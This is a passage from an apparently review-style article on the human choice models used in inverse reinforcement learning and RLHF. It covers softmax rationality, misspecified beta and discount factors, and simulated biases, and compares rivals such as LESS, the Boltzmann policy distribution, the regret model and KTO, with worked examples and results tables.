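In experiments on three simulated grids, reaching a goal earned a reward of 3 and stopping at a closer point earned 1. The simulated person either underestimated the chance of slipping off course or discounted the future too heavily. As the bias grew, the error in the inferred value of the goal rose less than proportionally with the divergence between the assumed and actual choice models. The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, with simulated players who misjudged the physics or had not finished learning.

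The guarantee explains little of this success. For a wrong discount factor, they bound the divergence by

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × (error in the discount factor) / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)),

where γ₁ and γ₂ are the assumed and true discount factors. With five actions, rewards up to 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, this gives 500. Since no two candidate values of the goal differed by more than 3, such a bound says practically nothing, and the reassurance has to come from the simulations.

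Hong and colleagues also collected Lunar Lander games from ten people, who tended to crash because they misjudged gravity. They trained one policy to imitate all ten, then inferred the landing pad's position using a series of models that mixed near-optimal play with this imitation. The error fell gradually as the share of imitation increased, which supports the claim that better models give better rewards. But the last model in the series was, by construction, a perfect model of the imitated players, and the unknown reward was a single number, so the experiment doesn't show that softmax is close enough to real people for tasks with many unknown preferences.

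### Errors that leave the best policy unchanged

A wrong noise curve may do no harm if the learner only needs to know the best policy. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the exact conditions for a learner that assumes softmax over Q*. The learned reward is guaranteed to have the same optimal policies as the true one if and only if the person takes every action with some probability and, in each situation, takes the optimal actions most often.

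The conditions allow many departures from softmax. The person's errors can follow the probit curve or occur at a constant rate, or 10% of their answers can be random. A learner that assumes perfect choice cannot tolerate these errors, so this result is a good reason to prefer softmax to perfect choice for inference.

However, the theorem assumes unlimited data and a reward flexible enough to reproduce the observed behaviour exactly. A learner with ten comparisons and a single weight has neither, which is why one blunder could reverse its conclusion. The theorem also excludes anyone who usually takes a worse option, including the short-sighted walker, and it covers only optimal policies in the environment where the learner observed the person. A wrong β is the only error in the choice model that is sure to preserve the order of all policies.

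### Near-indifference and the discount factor

Skalse and Abate's first analysis classifies two rewards only as equivalent or not, while their 2024 analysis measures how far apart they are. It first removes the differences that can't affect the order of policies, then rescales both rewards to the same length. The distance is 0 if the rewards order all policies identically and 1 if they order them in exactly opposite ways. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the rewards.

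Skalse and Abate prove that, by this measure, no continuous choice model is robust to small changes in behaviour if the learner considers every reward of some given size. This includes softmax over Q* and causal entropy maximisation, which are both continuous. However small the allowed change in policy, there are two rewards for which the model produces policies within that distance of each other, even though the two rewards rank policies in nearly opposite ways.

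A walker who prefers the park to the main road by only 0.001 takes the park on 50.1% of evenings when β is 5. If some small habit reduces this to 49.9%, the learner infers that she prefers the main road, even though the inferred gap differs from the true gap by only about 0.002.

Hong and colleagues measure the error in a learned reward by its ordinary distance from the true reward. Skalse and Abate object that this distance can be tiny when the two rewards rank policies in opposite orders, which they count as the largest possible error, and huge when the rewards differ only in scale and so rank policies the same way. They also criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming a unique true reward, which most real problems lack, and for leaving it unclear when the curvature condition holds.

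This objection is weaker if the walker is nearly indifferent, because sending her down the wrong road then reduces her reward by only 0.001. But her choices determine only the product of reward and β, so they can't show whether she is. She would also take the park on 50.1% of evenings if she preferred it by 1 and chose very noisily, with β = 0.005. The same mistake would then reduce her reward by 1 every evening.

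The result on discount factors is more surprising. In their later paper, Skalse and Abate prove that two nearly equal discount factors may not lead to similar policy orderings, although they had presumed so in the earlier one. However small the error in the discount factor, the learned reward can be at a distance of at least 0.5 from the true one in any environment where actions make a difference. They prove the same for small errors in the learner's model of how the environment responds to actions.

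Suppose a walker discounts future reward by a factor of 0.9 per step, and the learner assumes 0.91. A steep lane has a reward of −900 and leads at the next step to a view with a reward of 1,001.1. At her discount factor, the lane and the view are together worth about 1, so with β = 1 she chooses the lane over a main road worth 0 on 73.1% of evenings. If the learner is given the lane's reward, it infers a reward of 990.1 for the view, which is only about 1% too low. But at her own discount factor, the lane and the learned view are together worth −8.9, so the learned reward favours the main road.

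The worst case requires large rewards that nearly cancel. If the lane has a reward of −0.9 and the view has a reward of 2.11, the learner infers 2.09 for the view and values the whole route at 0.98 instead of 1. Large, nearly canceling rewards are unlikely on a walk home, but more plausible for someone who gives up years for a degree. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards might avoid their negative results, as long as the restricted set includes the true reward.

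A learner with the wrong discount factor can also copy the walker correctly in the same place. The error matters when a robot plans with a different discount factor or when the view moves further away. As with feature matching, the pragmatic defence is much safer for imitation than for learning what someone wants.

### Simulated people with known biases

Worst cases don't show how typical biases affect the learned reward. Chan and colleagues simulated eight kinds of faulty human planning, including optimism, loss aversion, short-sightedness, attention only to the most intense moment of an experience, and softmax choice itself. Each fault alters one part of the calculation of future rewards, and a parameter sets its strength.

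The experiment used 20 randomly generated decision problems, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible rewards. A learner observed up to 30 actions and updated its probabilities by Bayes' rule. Its score was the average negative log of the probability it gave to the true reward, so lower was better. A learner that kept its equal starting probabilities would score ln 64, or about 4.16.

When the learner knew the exact bias, every bias except loss aversion could, at some strength, make a person's choices reveal more about the reward than a perfectly rational person's. Optimism was the most informative, followed by treating an action's possible outcomes as almost equally likely, and then softmax with β = 10. Biased choices can reveal more because a rational person may act identically under several rewards that would lead a biased person to act differently. In one grid, the rational walker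 always went round a hole to reach the larger prize. The short-sighted walker went for a smaller, nearer prize whenever it was worth anything, so the learner could tell whether that prize had value.

A simulated motorway merge gave the same result. The simulation used four possible rewards and varied how far ahead the driver planned. The last two columns come from a second inference method, which gives a single estimate of the reward.

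| Planning horizon | Log loss (lower is better) | Similarity of learned and true reward (1 is perfect) | Normalised return from the learned reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 steps | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 steps | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 steps | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The learner found out almost nothing from the most far-sighted driver, because that driver merged in much the same way under all four rewards. Its log loss was close to 1.386, the loss from its starting probabilities of a quarter for each reward.

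These gains disappeared when the learner didn't know the bias. Chan and colleagues repeated the inference with a learner that assumed softmax with β = 10 for everyone. It did far worse than one with the correct model, and in some cases worse than a learner that ignored the behaviour. So softmax is not a safe approximation when nothing better is available. But the learner didn't need a perfect model. In many cases, a learner that knew the kind of bias but had its strength wrong, or that confused one form of short-sightedness with another, still did better than one that assumed softmax.

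The simulations show that plausible biases can ruin inference with softmax, but they don't show that real people have these biases at these strengths. The choice of β = 10 probably also contributed to the poor inference. It implies that errors are rare, so every choice, including the biased ones, strongly affects the inferred reward.

### Fitting β to the person

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested whether a better-fitting β reduces error in the learned reward. They gave simulated people known rewards, found the β that best explained the feedback these people gave, then used that β to infer unknown rewards from five more pieces of feedback. The tasks were small grids with coloured squares, and the feedback was demonstrations, comparisons or emergency stops.

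When people chose by softmax, learning the reward with a fitted β worked almost as well as using the true β. The usual default, β = 1, worked much worse for people whose choices were very noisy. Overestimating β did considerably more harm than underestimating it.

An example with two candidate rewards shows the asymmetry. In one, the park is better by 1, and in the other, the main road is better by 1. The walker prefers the park and has β = 1, but this evening she takes the main road. Starting from equal probabilities, a learner that assumes the correct β gives the wrong reward a probability of 73%. A learner that assumes β = 5 gives it 99.3%, and one that assumes β = 0.2 gives it 55%. Ghosal and colleagues prove that, after a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the person never makes mistakes, the true reward remains a best fit whatever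 β the learner assumes. Assuming too low a β therefore mainly slows learning.

This doesn't contradict the theorem that a wrong β preserves the order of policies. The theorem assumes unlimited data and lets the learned reward grow or shrink to compensate. Ghosal and colleagues' learner had little feedback and chose from 1,000 fixed rewards, so it could compensate much less.

The theorem also doesn't cover a learner that combines kinds of feedback with different values of β. In one simulation, β was 0.1 for demonstrations and 10 for comparisons. A learner that assumes β is 1 for both will infer reward gaps that are ten times too small from the demonstrations and ten times too large from the comparisons. Ghosal and colleagues found that using the correct values mattered especially when the learner chose which feedback to request. Even when β was the same for every kind of feedback, comparisons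 were more informative than demonstrations if people were noisy, and less informative if they were reliable.

In simulations of biased people, fitting β reduced the loss from short-sightedness and from attention to the most intense moment, but not the loss from optimism. Even where fitting β helped, a learner given a correct model of the bias often did much better.

The example of the short-sighted walker suggests that a low β has limited benefit because it delays the error without correcting it. The learner starts out thinking it equally likely that the pond is worth 0 or 1, then sees the walker take the main road on five evenings. With β = 5, the evidence favours the wrong value by about 2 million to 1. With β = 0.5, it favours the wrong value by only 3.6 to 1, so the learner stays reasonably cautious. But after 100 evenings, 88 of them on the main road, even the learner with β = 0.5 favours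 the wrong value by about 300 million to 1.

Softmax can fit a person's choices well and still make reward learning less accurate. When the simulated person's discount factor was 0.1, softmax reproduced her behaviour almost perfectly, but the learner that assumed softmax did worse than one that knew her bias. Nearly all the candidate rewards fitted her behaviour equally well. When the simulated person was extremely optimistic, none of the candidates fitted well.

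Seven people also took part in a user study, each giving five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned rewards. The controls for demonstrations were deliberately slippery. Fitting β improved learning from demonstrations but made no difference to learning from comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the learner chose between the two kinds of feedback. The study provides evidence from real people for calibrating β, but the sample was very small and the task was designed to make one kind of feedback unreliable.

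### From a slightly wrong reward to behaviour

The last premise is true if the reward is nearly right everywhere. Suppose the learned total reward of every plan is within ε of the true total. The learned reward then overrates the plan it ranks best by at most ε and underrates the truly best plan by at most ε, so choosing by it loses at most 2ε of true reward. But errors in single steps can add up. With a discount factor of 0.98, an error of ε at every step can change the total by 50ε.

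A learned reward can have a small average error and still lead to bad choices. Suppose a language model has 1,000 possible replies with true rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1. The learned reward is exact except that it gives a score of 2 to one reply whose true reward is 0. The average error is 0.002, but a developer who picks the highest-scoring reply gets that worthless one every time.

The damage depends on how hard the developer optimises the learned reward. If all the replies start out equally likely and the penalty for moving away from the original model has strength τ = 1, the trained model gives the worthless reply about 0.4% of the time. At τ = 0.1, it does so 99.5% of the time. So the defence can hold in RLHF, but only if the penalty limits how much the developer uses the learned reward. In the CleanRM experiments, a language model behaved more safely when trained with a corrected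 reward model, which suggests that such damage can be substantial in practice.

The motorway table gives the defence some support. With the seven-step driver, the learned reward had a similarity of only 0.350 to the true one but still earned a normalised return of 0.856. With the three-step driver, the similarity was almost perfect, yet the return was lower than with the five-step driver. Many rewards lead to much the same merge, so a badly wrong reward can be good enough for that task, and good performance on one task is weak evidence that the reward is right.

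Much of this tolerance disappears when the learned reward is used in a new environment. Hong and colleagues give no bound on the resulting behaviour because there are always environments that magnify a small error in the reward, and someone who doesn't know where the reward will be used can't rule them out.

Villin and colleagues, whose experts demonstrate under several different conditions, do obtain a bound on behaviour. If their assumptions hold, the loss under those conditions shrinks roughly as one over the number of rounds of demonstrations. A wrong β, or another departure from the model, adds a loss proportional to how far the expert falls short of the optimum. This is the most precise form of the defence, and it works for experts who are close to optimal. For someone like the short-sighted walker, this added loss may be large, and more demonstrations of the same kind would not remove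 it.

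## Rival choice models and why they have not replaced softmax

If people's habits or short-sightedness bias a learned reward, more data of the same kind won't correct the bias, so the obvious remedy is a better model of how people choose. Researchers have proposed several, most of which change one of softmax's assumptions about people but keep the exponential somewhere else. Few researchers have tested whether these models can recover known rewards from real people's choices.

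### Counting similar routes together

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, drop the claim that every option competes separately. Their model, LESS, gives a trajectory ξ the probability

P(ξ) proportional to exp(r(ξ)) / Σ s(ξ, ξ′), with the sum running over all trajectories ξ′.

The similarity s is highest when two trajectories have the same features, and falls along a bell curve as their features diverge. If three routes are nearly identical, the sum of similarities for each is about three times as large, so together they get the probability of a single route. Nested logit does something similar but, unlike LESS, requires fixed groups.

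Bobu and colleagues tested LESS on 77 people, who picked a path round an obstacle on a screen. Of the 40 who saw one good path on each side, 47.5% went left. The other 37 saw two more paths on the right, similar to the first, and 41% of them went left. For this second group, softmax predicts 23% and LESS predicts 47.5%. The researchers' test rejects the softmax prediction and not the LESS one, but it treats the first group's 47.5% as exact. Allowing for sampling error in both groups raises the p-value against softmax from about 0.01 to about 0.08, so the evidence from this small study is suggestive.

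A softmax learner also infers too little from a demonstration when many other good movements resemble it, because they enlarge the partition function, and too much when few do. Bobu and colleagues had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, in one task while keeping it away from a laptop. They approximated the partition function with random samples of 10 to 1,000 trajectories and checked how much the inferred reward depended on the sample. In the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent results than softmax with one demonstration and up to 100 sampled trajectories, but softmax was more consistent when they pooled all 12 demonstrations. Neither result shows which model was more accurate, because nobody knew the participants' true rewards.

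LESS needs a list of features for judging similarity and must compare each trajectory with all the others. Its extra factor also depends on the whole trajectory, so a learner can't use the backward pass that makes softmax over routes fast.

### Errors that repeat

Softmax treats each choice as an independent draw. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, suppose instead that a person settles on a policy and sticks to it. The probability density of a policy π is proportional to exp(β J(π)), where J(π) is the policy's expected total reward. An observer can then use a person's past actions to predict her next ones.

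Suppose the park is better than the main road by 0.2, and a policy is a fixed probability of taking the park. Some walkers nearly always take the park, some nearly always take the main road, and some vary. The model scores each policy by its average reward per evening, with β = 5 and a starting weighting that, like Laidlaw and Dragan's, favours consistent policies. It gives the main road a probability of 33% on the first evening. This rises to 79% after one evening on the main road and 95% after four. Ordinary softmax predicts 26.9% every evening.

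This should make a learner more cautious. Take two candidate rewards, one that puts the main road ahead by 0.2 and one that puts the park ahead by 0.2. After ten evenings on the main road, ordinary softmax favours the first by about 22,000 to 1. In the policy version of this example, the ratio is 2.6 to 1, and no number of further evenings can push it above 2.7, because the evenings reveal one policy rather than ten separate judgements.

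Laidlaw and Dragan tested their model on records of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. They took the game's objective as the players' reward and predicted each action from the earlier ones in the same game. In all three kitchens they tested, softmax was no more accurate than random guessing. Their model did nearly as well as a network trained to copy other players, without training on any human data. This is unusually direct evidence against softmax as a description of people, because the researchers had good reason to think they knew what the players wanted.

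Laidlaw and Dragan go too far when they conclude that nobody can use softmax to infer the correct reward if it can't explain behaviour when the reward is known. A learner that assumes softmax can still recover the best policy from enough data if people take the best action most often in every situation. But the Overcooked players sometimes repeated the same poor action each time they returned to a situation, a case this guarantee doesn't cover. Laidlaw and Dragan leave reward inference to future work.

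Their method also requires a lot of computation. A policy specifies action probabilities for every situation, so the space of policies is enormous. Laidlaw and Dragan train one network to generate policies, a second to keep them diverse, and a third to predict actions from thousands of simulated games. Anyone inferring a reward would in principle have to account for how all this changes with every candidate reward.

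### False beliefs, temptation and limited foresight

Other models describe the faulty planning itself. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) allows a person to have false beliefs and to discount the future hyperbolically, so that a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value. If k = 1 per day, a person choosing between $100 now and $110 tomorrow takes the $100, because the $110 is worth only $55 to her today. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 to her and $100 in 30 days only $3.23, so she plans to wait for the $110, then changes her mind on day 30. A "naive" person doesn't foresee this reversal, while a "sophisticated" one does and avoids the temptation. Both still choose their next action by softmax.

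In one example, a diner goes to a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. A model without temptation infers that he prefers doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' model gives a 59% probability that he prefers the café, because on his one visit there he took a longer route that avoided passing a doughnut shop, as someone resisting temptation would. When the researchers asked 50 people, 54% said he preferred the café. These figures are close, but 27 out of 50 is hardly distinguishable from an even split. The experiment also tested how observers interpret an imaginary diner rather than how real diners choose, and Evans and colleagues ask for a better standard than human judgement. Their learner searches over every combination of preferences, beliefs, type of planner, discount rate and noise level, which is feasible in a small grid but quickly becomes impractical in larger settings.

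Kim and colleagues have better data on limited foresight. Their model mixes several planners that use the same reward but sum it over different numbers of steps, and the mixture depends on the situation. They fitted it to data from 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated motorway. The table shows how often each model's most probable action matched the person's in episodes held out from training.

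| Model | Crossing | Overtaking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard adversarial IRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed planning depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Mixture of depths, fixed within an episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Mixture of depths that varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Copying people's actions, with no reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |
| Simple rule based on time to collision | 48.5% | 79.4% |

Among models that learn a reward, limited foresight clearly improves prediction. But if the only goal is to predict what these people do, copying their behaviour works better than learning a reward, and on the motorway a simple rule works as well as copying.

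The learned rewards changed much less than the predictions. The new model's rewards correlated with those of standard IRL at about 0.75 on average in the crossing task and 0.86 in the overtaking task. Rewards from two training runs of the same method correlated at about 0.80 to 0.85 and 0.83 to 0.88, respectively. So changing the planner altered the rewards only slightly more than rerunning the training did, if at all. This doesn't show that either reward is correct, but someone who only needs the reward has little reason in these tasks to use the new model, which takes 4.0 to 4.4 times as much processor time per round of training.

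Models with shorter planning horizons can work at scale, though. Kim and colleagues cite research on Google Maps in which a model with a ten-step horizon predicted routes at least as well as one with an unlimited horizon.

### What a comparison is about

The usual model of how people compare short clips of behaviour, "partial return", assumes that they add up the reward within each clip. Knox and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how good the decisions were. They measure this by regret, the amount by which the actions in a clip reduce the best total reward still achievable.

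Suppose every minute of walking gives a reward of −1, and a walker starts five minutes from home. In one clip she walks towards home for two minutes, and in the other she walks away for two minutes. Each clip has a total reward of −2, so the partial return model predicts that people are indifferent. But walking away leaves her seven minutes from home, so her total reward by the time she gets home is at best −9, instead of −5. The regret of walking away is therefore 4, while the regret of walking towards home is zero. With β = 1, the regret model predicts that 98% of people prefer the clip in which she walks towards home.

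*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) makes explicit that the regret model is itself a softmax, with a different quantity inside the exponential. According to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), the regret model fits a dataset of human preferences better than partial return does and leads to learned rewards that suit people better. However, the learner has to work out the best achievable future for each candidate reward. A later method, contrastive preference learning, avoids this by learning a policy directly from the comparisons.

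The choice between the regret and partial return models makes no difference to a language model reward fitted to whole replies. The two models agree when clips start from the same situation and run to the end, and when each action has only one possible result. Two complete replies to the same prompt meet these conditions, since adding a given word to a text always produces the same new text.

Knox and colleagues also suggest keeping the model and designing the interface so that people's answers better fit its assumptions. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* takes up this idea. If it works, the model would describe people more accurately, at least while they are giving feedback.

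In 2024 Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues published Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), a method that draws on prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and give losses more weight. KTO trains a language model on single replies that someone has marked good or bad. It measures how far training has raised a reply's probability, compares this with a reference point, and puts the difference through a logistic function. Ethayarajh and colleagues chose this S-shaped curve because Kahneman and Tversky's original was hard to optimise. Their usual settings weight good and bad replies equally, which leaves out loss aversion. They found that KTO matched or beat direct preference optimisation on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. This result supports KTO as a training objective but is little evidence about how annotators choose, because KTO values replies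 and doesn't predict which labels people will give.

### Keeping softmax and varying β

A less drastic repair is to let β vary with the situation, as *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) does. A learner can then treat the same person as reliable on quiet streets and unreliable in heavy traffic. The computation stays tractable, but the paper has only limited preliminary results. Also, if β can take any value in each situation, the learner cannot distinguish a strong preference expressed unreliably from a weak one expressed reliably.

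Horter and colleagues resolve this ambiguity with outside information. They ask a language model how likely it is that a cognitive bias influenced each human choice, and set

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))),

where D is the estimated probability of bias, θ is a threshold and k controls how sharply β falls around it. The estimate concerns the answer the person chose, not just the question. A statistician who gets the Linda problem right therefore keeps a high β, although the question misleads most people.

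If annotators choose a biased answer three times as often as the correct one, a learner with a fixed β gives the biased answer the higher reward. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, suppose the language model assigns the biased choices a D of 0.9 and the correct choice 0.1. Their β values are then 0.018 and 0.982. At the start of training, each label affects the reward gap in proportion to its β, so the three biased labels have a combined weight of 0.054 against 0.982 for the correct label, and the correct answer gets the higher reward. If the estimates are 0.6 and 0.4 instead, the β values are 0.27 and 0.73, and the biased answer still gets the higher reward because its labels have a combined weight of 0.81 against 0.73.

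The method therefore depends on the language model's estimates. Horter and colleagues tuned k and θ on questions with known answers, and for one of their two datasets they corrected the estimates using 20 labelled examples of each bias. They report that the resulting models chose unbiased answers more often and did no worse on unrelated tasks. But they made the training labels themselves, usually by marking the biased answer as preferred in three cases out of four. The experiment therefore shows that the method can undo a known kind of bias, but it does not show that the method finds the biases of real annotators.

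### Learning the choice model from data

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules out the simplest way to avoid choosing among these models, which is to train a neural network to learn both how people choose and what they want from their choices alone. A flexible network can fit the short-sighted walker's choices equally well by treating the walker as a far-sighted planner who places no value on the pond.

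Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried two extra assumptions. The first is that the learner knows the reward in some tasks, so it can learn from them how the person plans and use this to infer the reward in other tasks. For example, suppose a parcel that the walker certainly wants is at the far end of the park. If she still takes the main road, she is probably short-sighted, and the learner should stop concluding that she dislikes ponds. This works only if she plans in the same way when she isn't fetching parcels. The second assumption is that people are close to optimal, so the learner starts with a nearly optimal planner and adjusts it together with the reward.

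Shah and colleagues got mixed results with simulated people in small grids. Learning the planner could beat assuming the wrong one. But the learned planner had to be a neural network that only approximates planning, and this lost more accuracy than learning the planner gained. The researchers concluded that learners need some built-in knowledge of human biases. Better networks than those used in these 2019 experiments might reduce the loss from approximate planning, but would not remove the need for extra assumptions.

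In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest a more principled restriction than a list of known biases, which will miss some. They propose assuming "resource rationality", meaning that people make good use of limited time and mental effort. Habits, for example, save people the effort of planning. They say this assumption may avoid the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified.

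It does at least make testable predictions. If the walker is short-sighted because planning is tiring, she should choose the park more often when she has time to think or when the pond matters more to her. If she doesn't care about the pond, extra time should make no difference. A learner could compare hurried and unhurried evenings to tell the two apart. But this assumes that people choose better when they think longer, which a learner can't establish from their choices alone. That assumption is much more plausible than a constant β, and psychologists can test its consequences in tasks where they set the goal.

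### Why softmax persists

*Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (Lindner and El-Assady, 2022) gives the most direct explanation, which is that researchers use simple models of people mainly because these models make learning more tractable. Other explanations have less support, and some are only guesses. The table separates what researchers have said from what one has to infer.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Status |
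| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing cost | Lindner and El-Assady give it as the main reason; Kim and colleagues measured a fourfold cost | Documented |
| Simplicity and comparability with earlier work | *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* gives simplicity and the existing research as reasons to keep partial return | Documented for partial return against regret, conjecture for the logistic curve |
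| Too few datasets with known rewards | Bobu and colleagues say this complicates more realistic studies | Documented as an obstacle, conjecture as a cause |
| Extra parameters | LESS needs a similarity scale, and Horter and colleagues' method needs a threshold and a slope | The parameters are real, but their deterrent effect is conjecture |
| Software built around the logistic loss | No direct evidence | Conjecture |
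| Results that are good enough | Bobu and colleagues report great successes in robotics | Documented for some tasks, conjecture as a general explanation |

The extra computation rivals need is a convincing explanation for softmax's persistence in robotics and route planning, where most rivals don't allow a fast sum over routes. It can't explain softmax's persistence in RLHF, where a developer could add a small chance of random answers by changing one line of code. For the same reason, existing software can't explain much there either.

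The shortage of human choice data with known rewards probably matters more than the literature suggests. A developer who tries a new choice model for RLHF can't check the learned reward directly, only whether people prefer the final model's answers. If annotators overrate long answers when they supply the training data, they will probably do so again in the evaluation, and a choice model that corrects the bias may appear to make the product worse. A standard set of human choices with independently known rewards would let researchers show that a new model infers rewards more accurately. The Overcooked records come close, but they concern a game with a clear objective, and reward learning is least needed for such tasks.

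The choice of model also depends on the purpose of the research. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, observe that most earlier work assumed ideal or nearly ideal demonstrators and used the learned reward mainly as a "mathematical intermediary" for copying behaviour. Researchers with that aim can ignore a false account of motives as long as the copy performs well. Jarrett and colleagues want to understand the demonstrator instead, so their model needs more parameters to separately penalise deviations from habitual actions, from default beliefs about how the world works, and from default ways of updating those beliefs.

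### The case for a simple default

Lindner and El-Assady want models of human feedback to account for how people differ from one another, behave differently in different settings, and change as they learn or tire. They pose 18 research questions, such as how far a system should trust a particular user, but they don't offer a replacement for softmax, and they concede that realistic models will probably make reinforcement learning harder. They also criticise B-Pref, a benchmark with simulated teachers, because its simulated mistakes are based on neither human data nor research on cognitive biases. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and doubt that a single reward can represent a person's values. If they are right, a better choice model would help infer the reward more accurately, but that reward still couldn't represent the person's values.

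The main argument for keeping softmax as the default is that the wrong rival can also make learning worse. In simulations by Bobu and colleagues, a learner that assumed LESS did worse than one that assumed softmax when the simulated people chose by softmax, and better when they followed LESS. No rival has beaten softmax across driving, cooking games, robot demonstrations and comparisons of text, and a researcher who picks the wrong one adds parameters without describing people's choices more accurately. Softmax's failures are also well studied, so its errors are easier to anticipate.

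This is a reasonable argument for starting with softmax when the designer doesn't know how people will err, but it is much weaker when the likely error is known. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, even a model that assumed the wrong strength of bias often beat softmax. So a designer whose users are obviously in a hurry, or whose annotators sometimes press the wrong key, should probably model that, even roughly.

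### Training in 2025 and 2026

Horter and colleagues, like the recent textbooks, still describe the logistic model as standard in RLHF, but it no longer supplies all of the reward in language-model training. For mathematics and programming, developers increasingly use rewards from programs that check the answer. DeepSeek's January 2025 report on its R1 reasoning model describes rule-based rewards for such tasks and learned reward models for general helpfulness. The companies with the most capable models publish too little about their methods for outsiders to tell how much they use each kind of reward.

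Developers also apply the logistic loss to data that involve no human choice. The Allen Institute for AI trained its Olmo 3 models, released in November 2025, partly with direct preference optimisation. Many of the preference pairs combined a reply from a strong language model with one from a much weaker model, and the strong model's reply was labelled as preferred. For such pairs, the logistic loss is only a way to raise the probability of one reply relative to the other, so evidence about how people choose has no bearing on its use.
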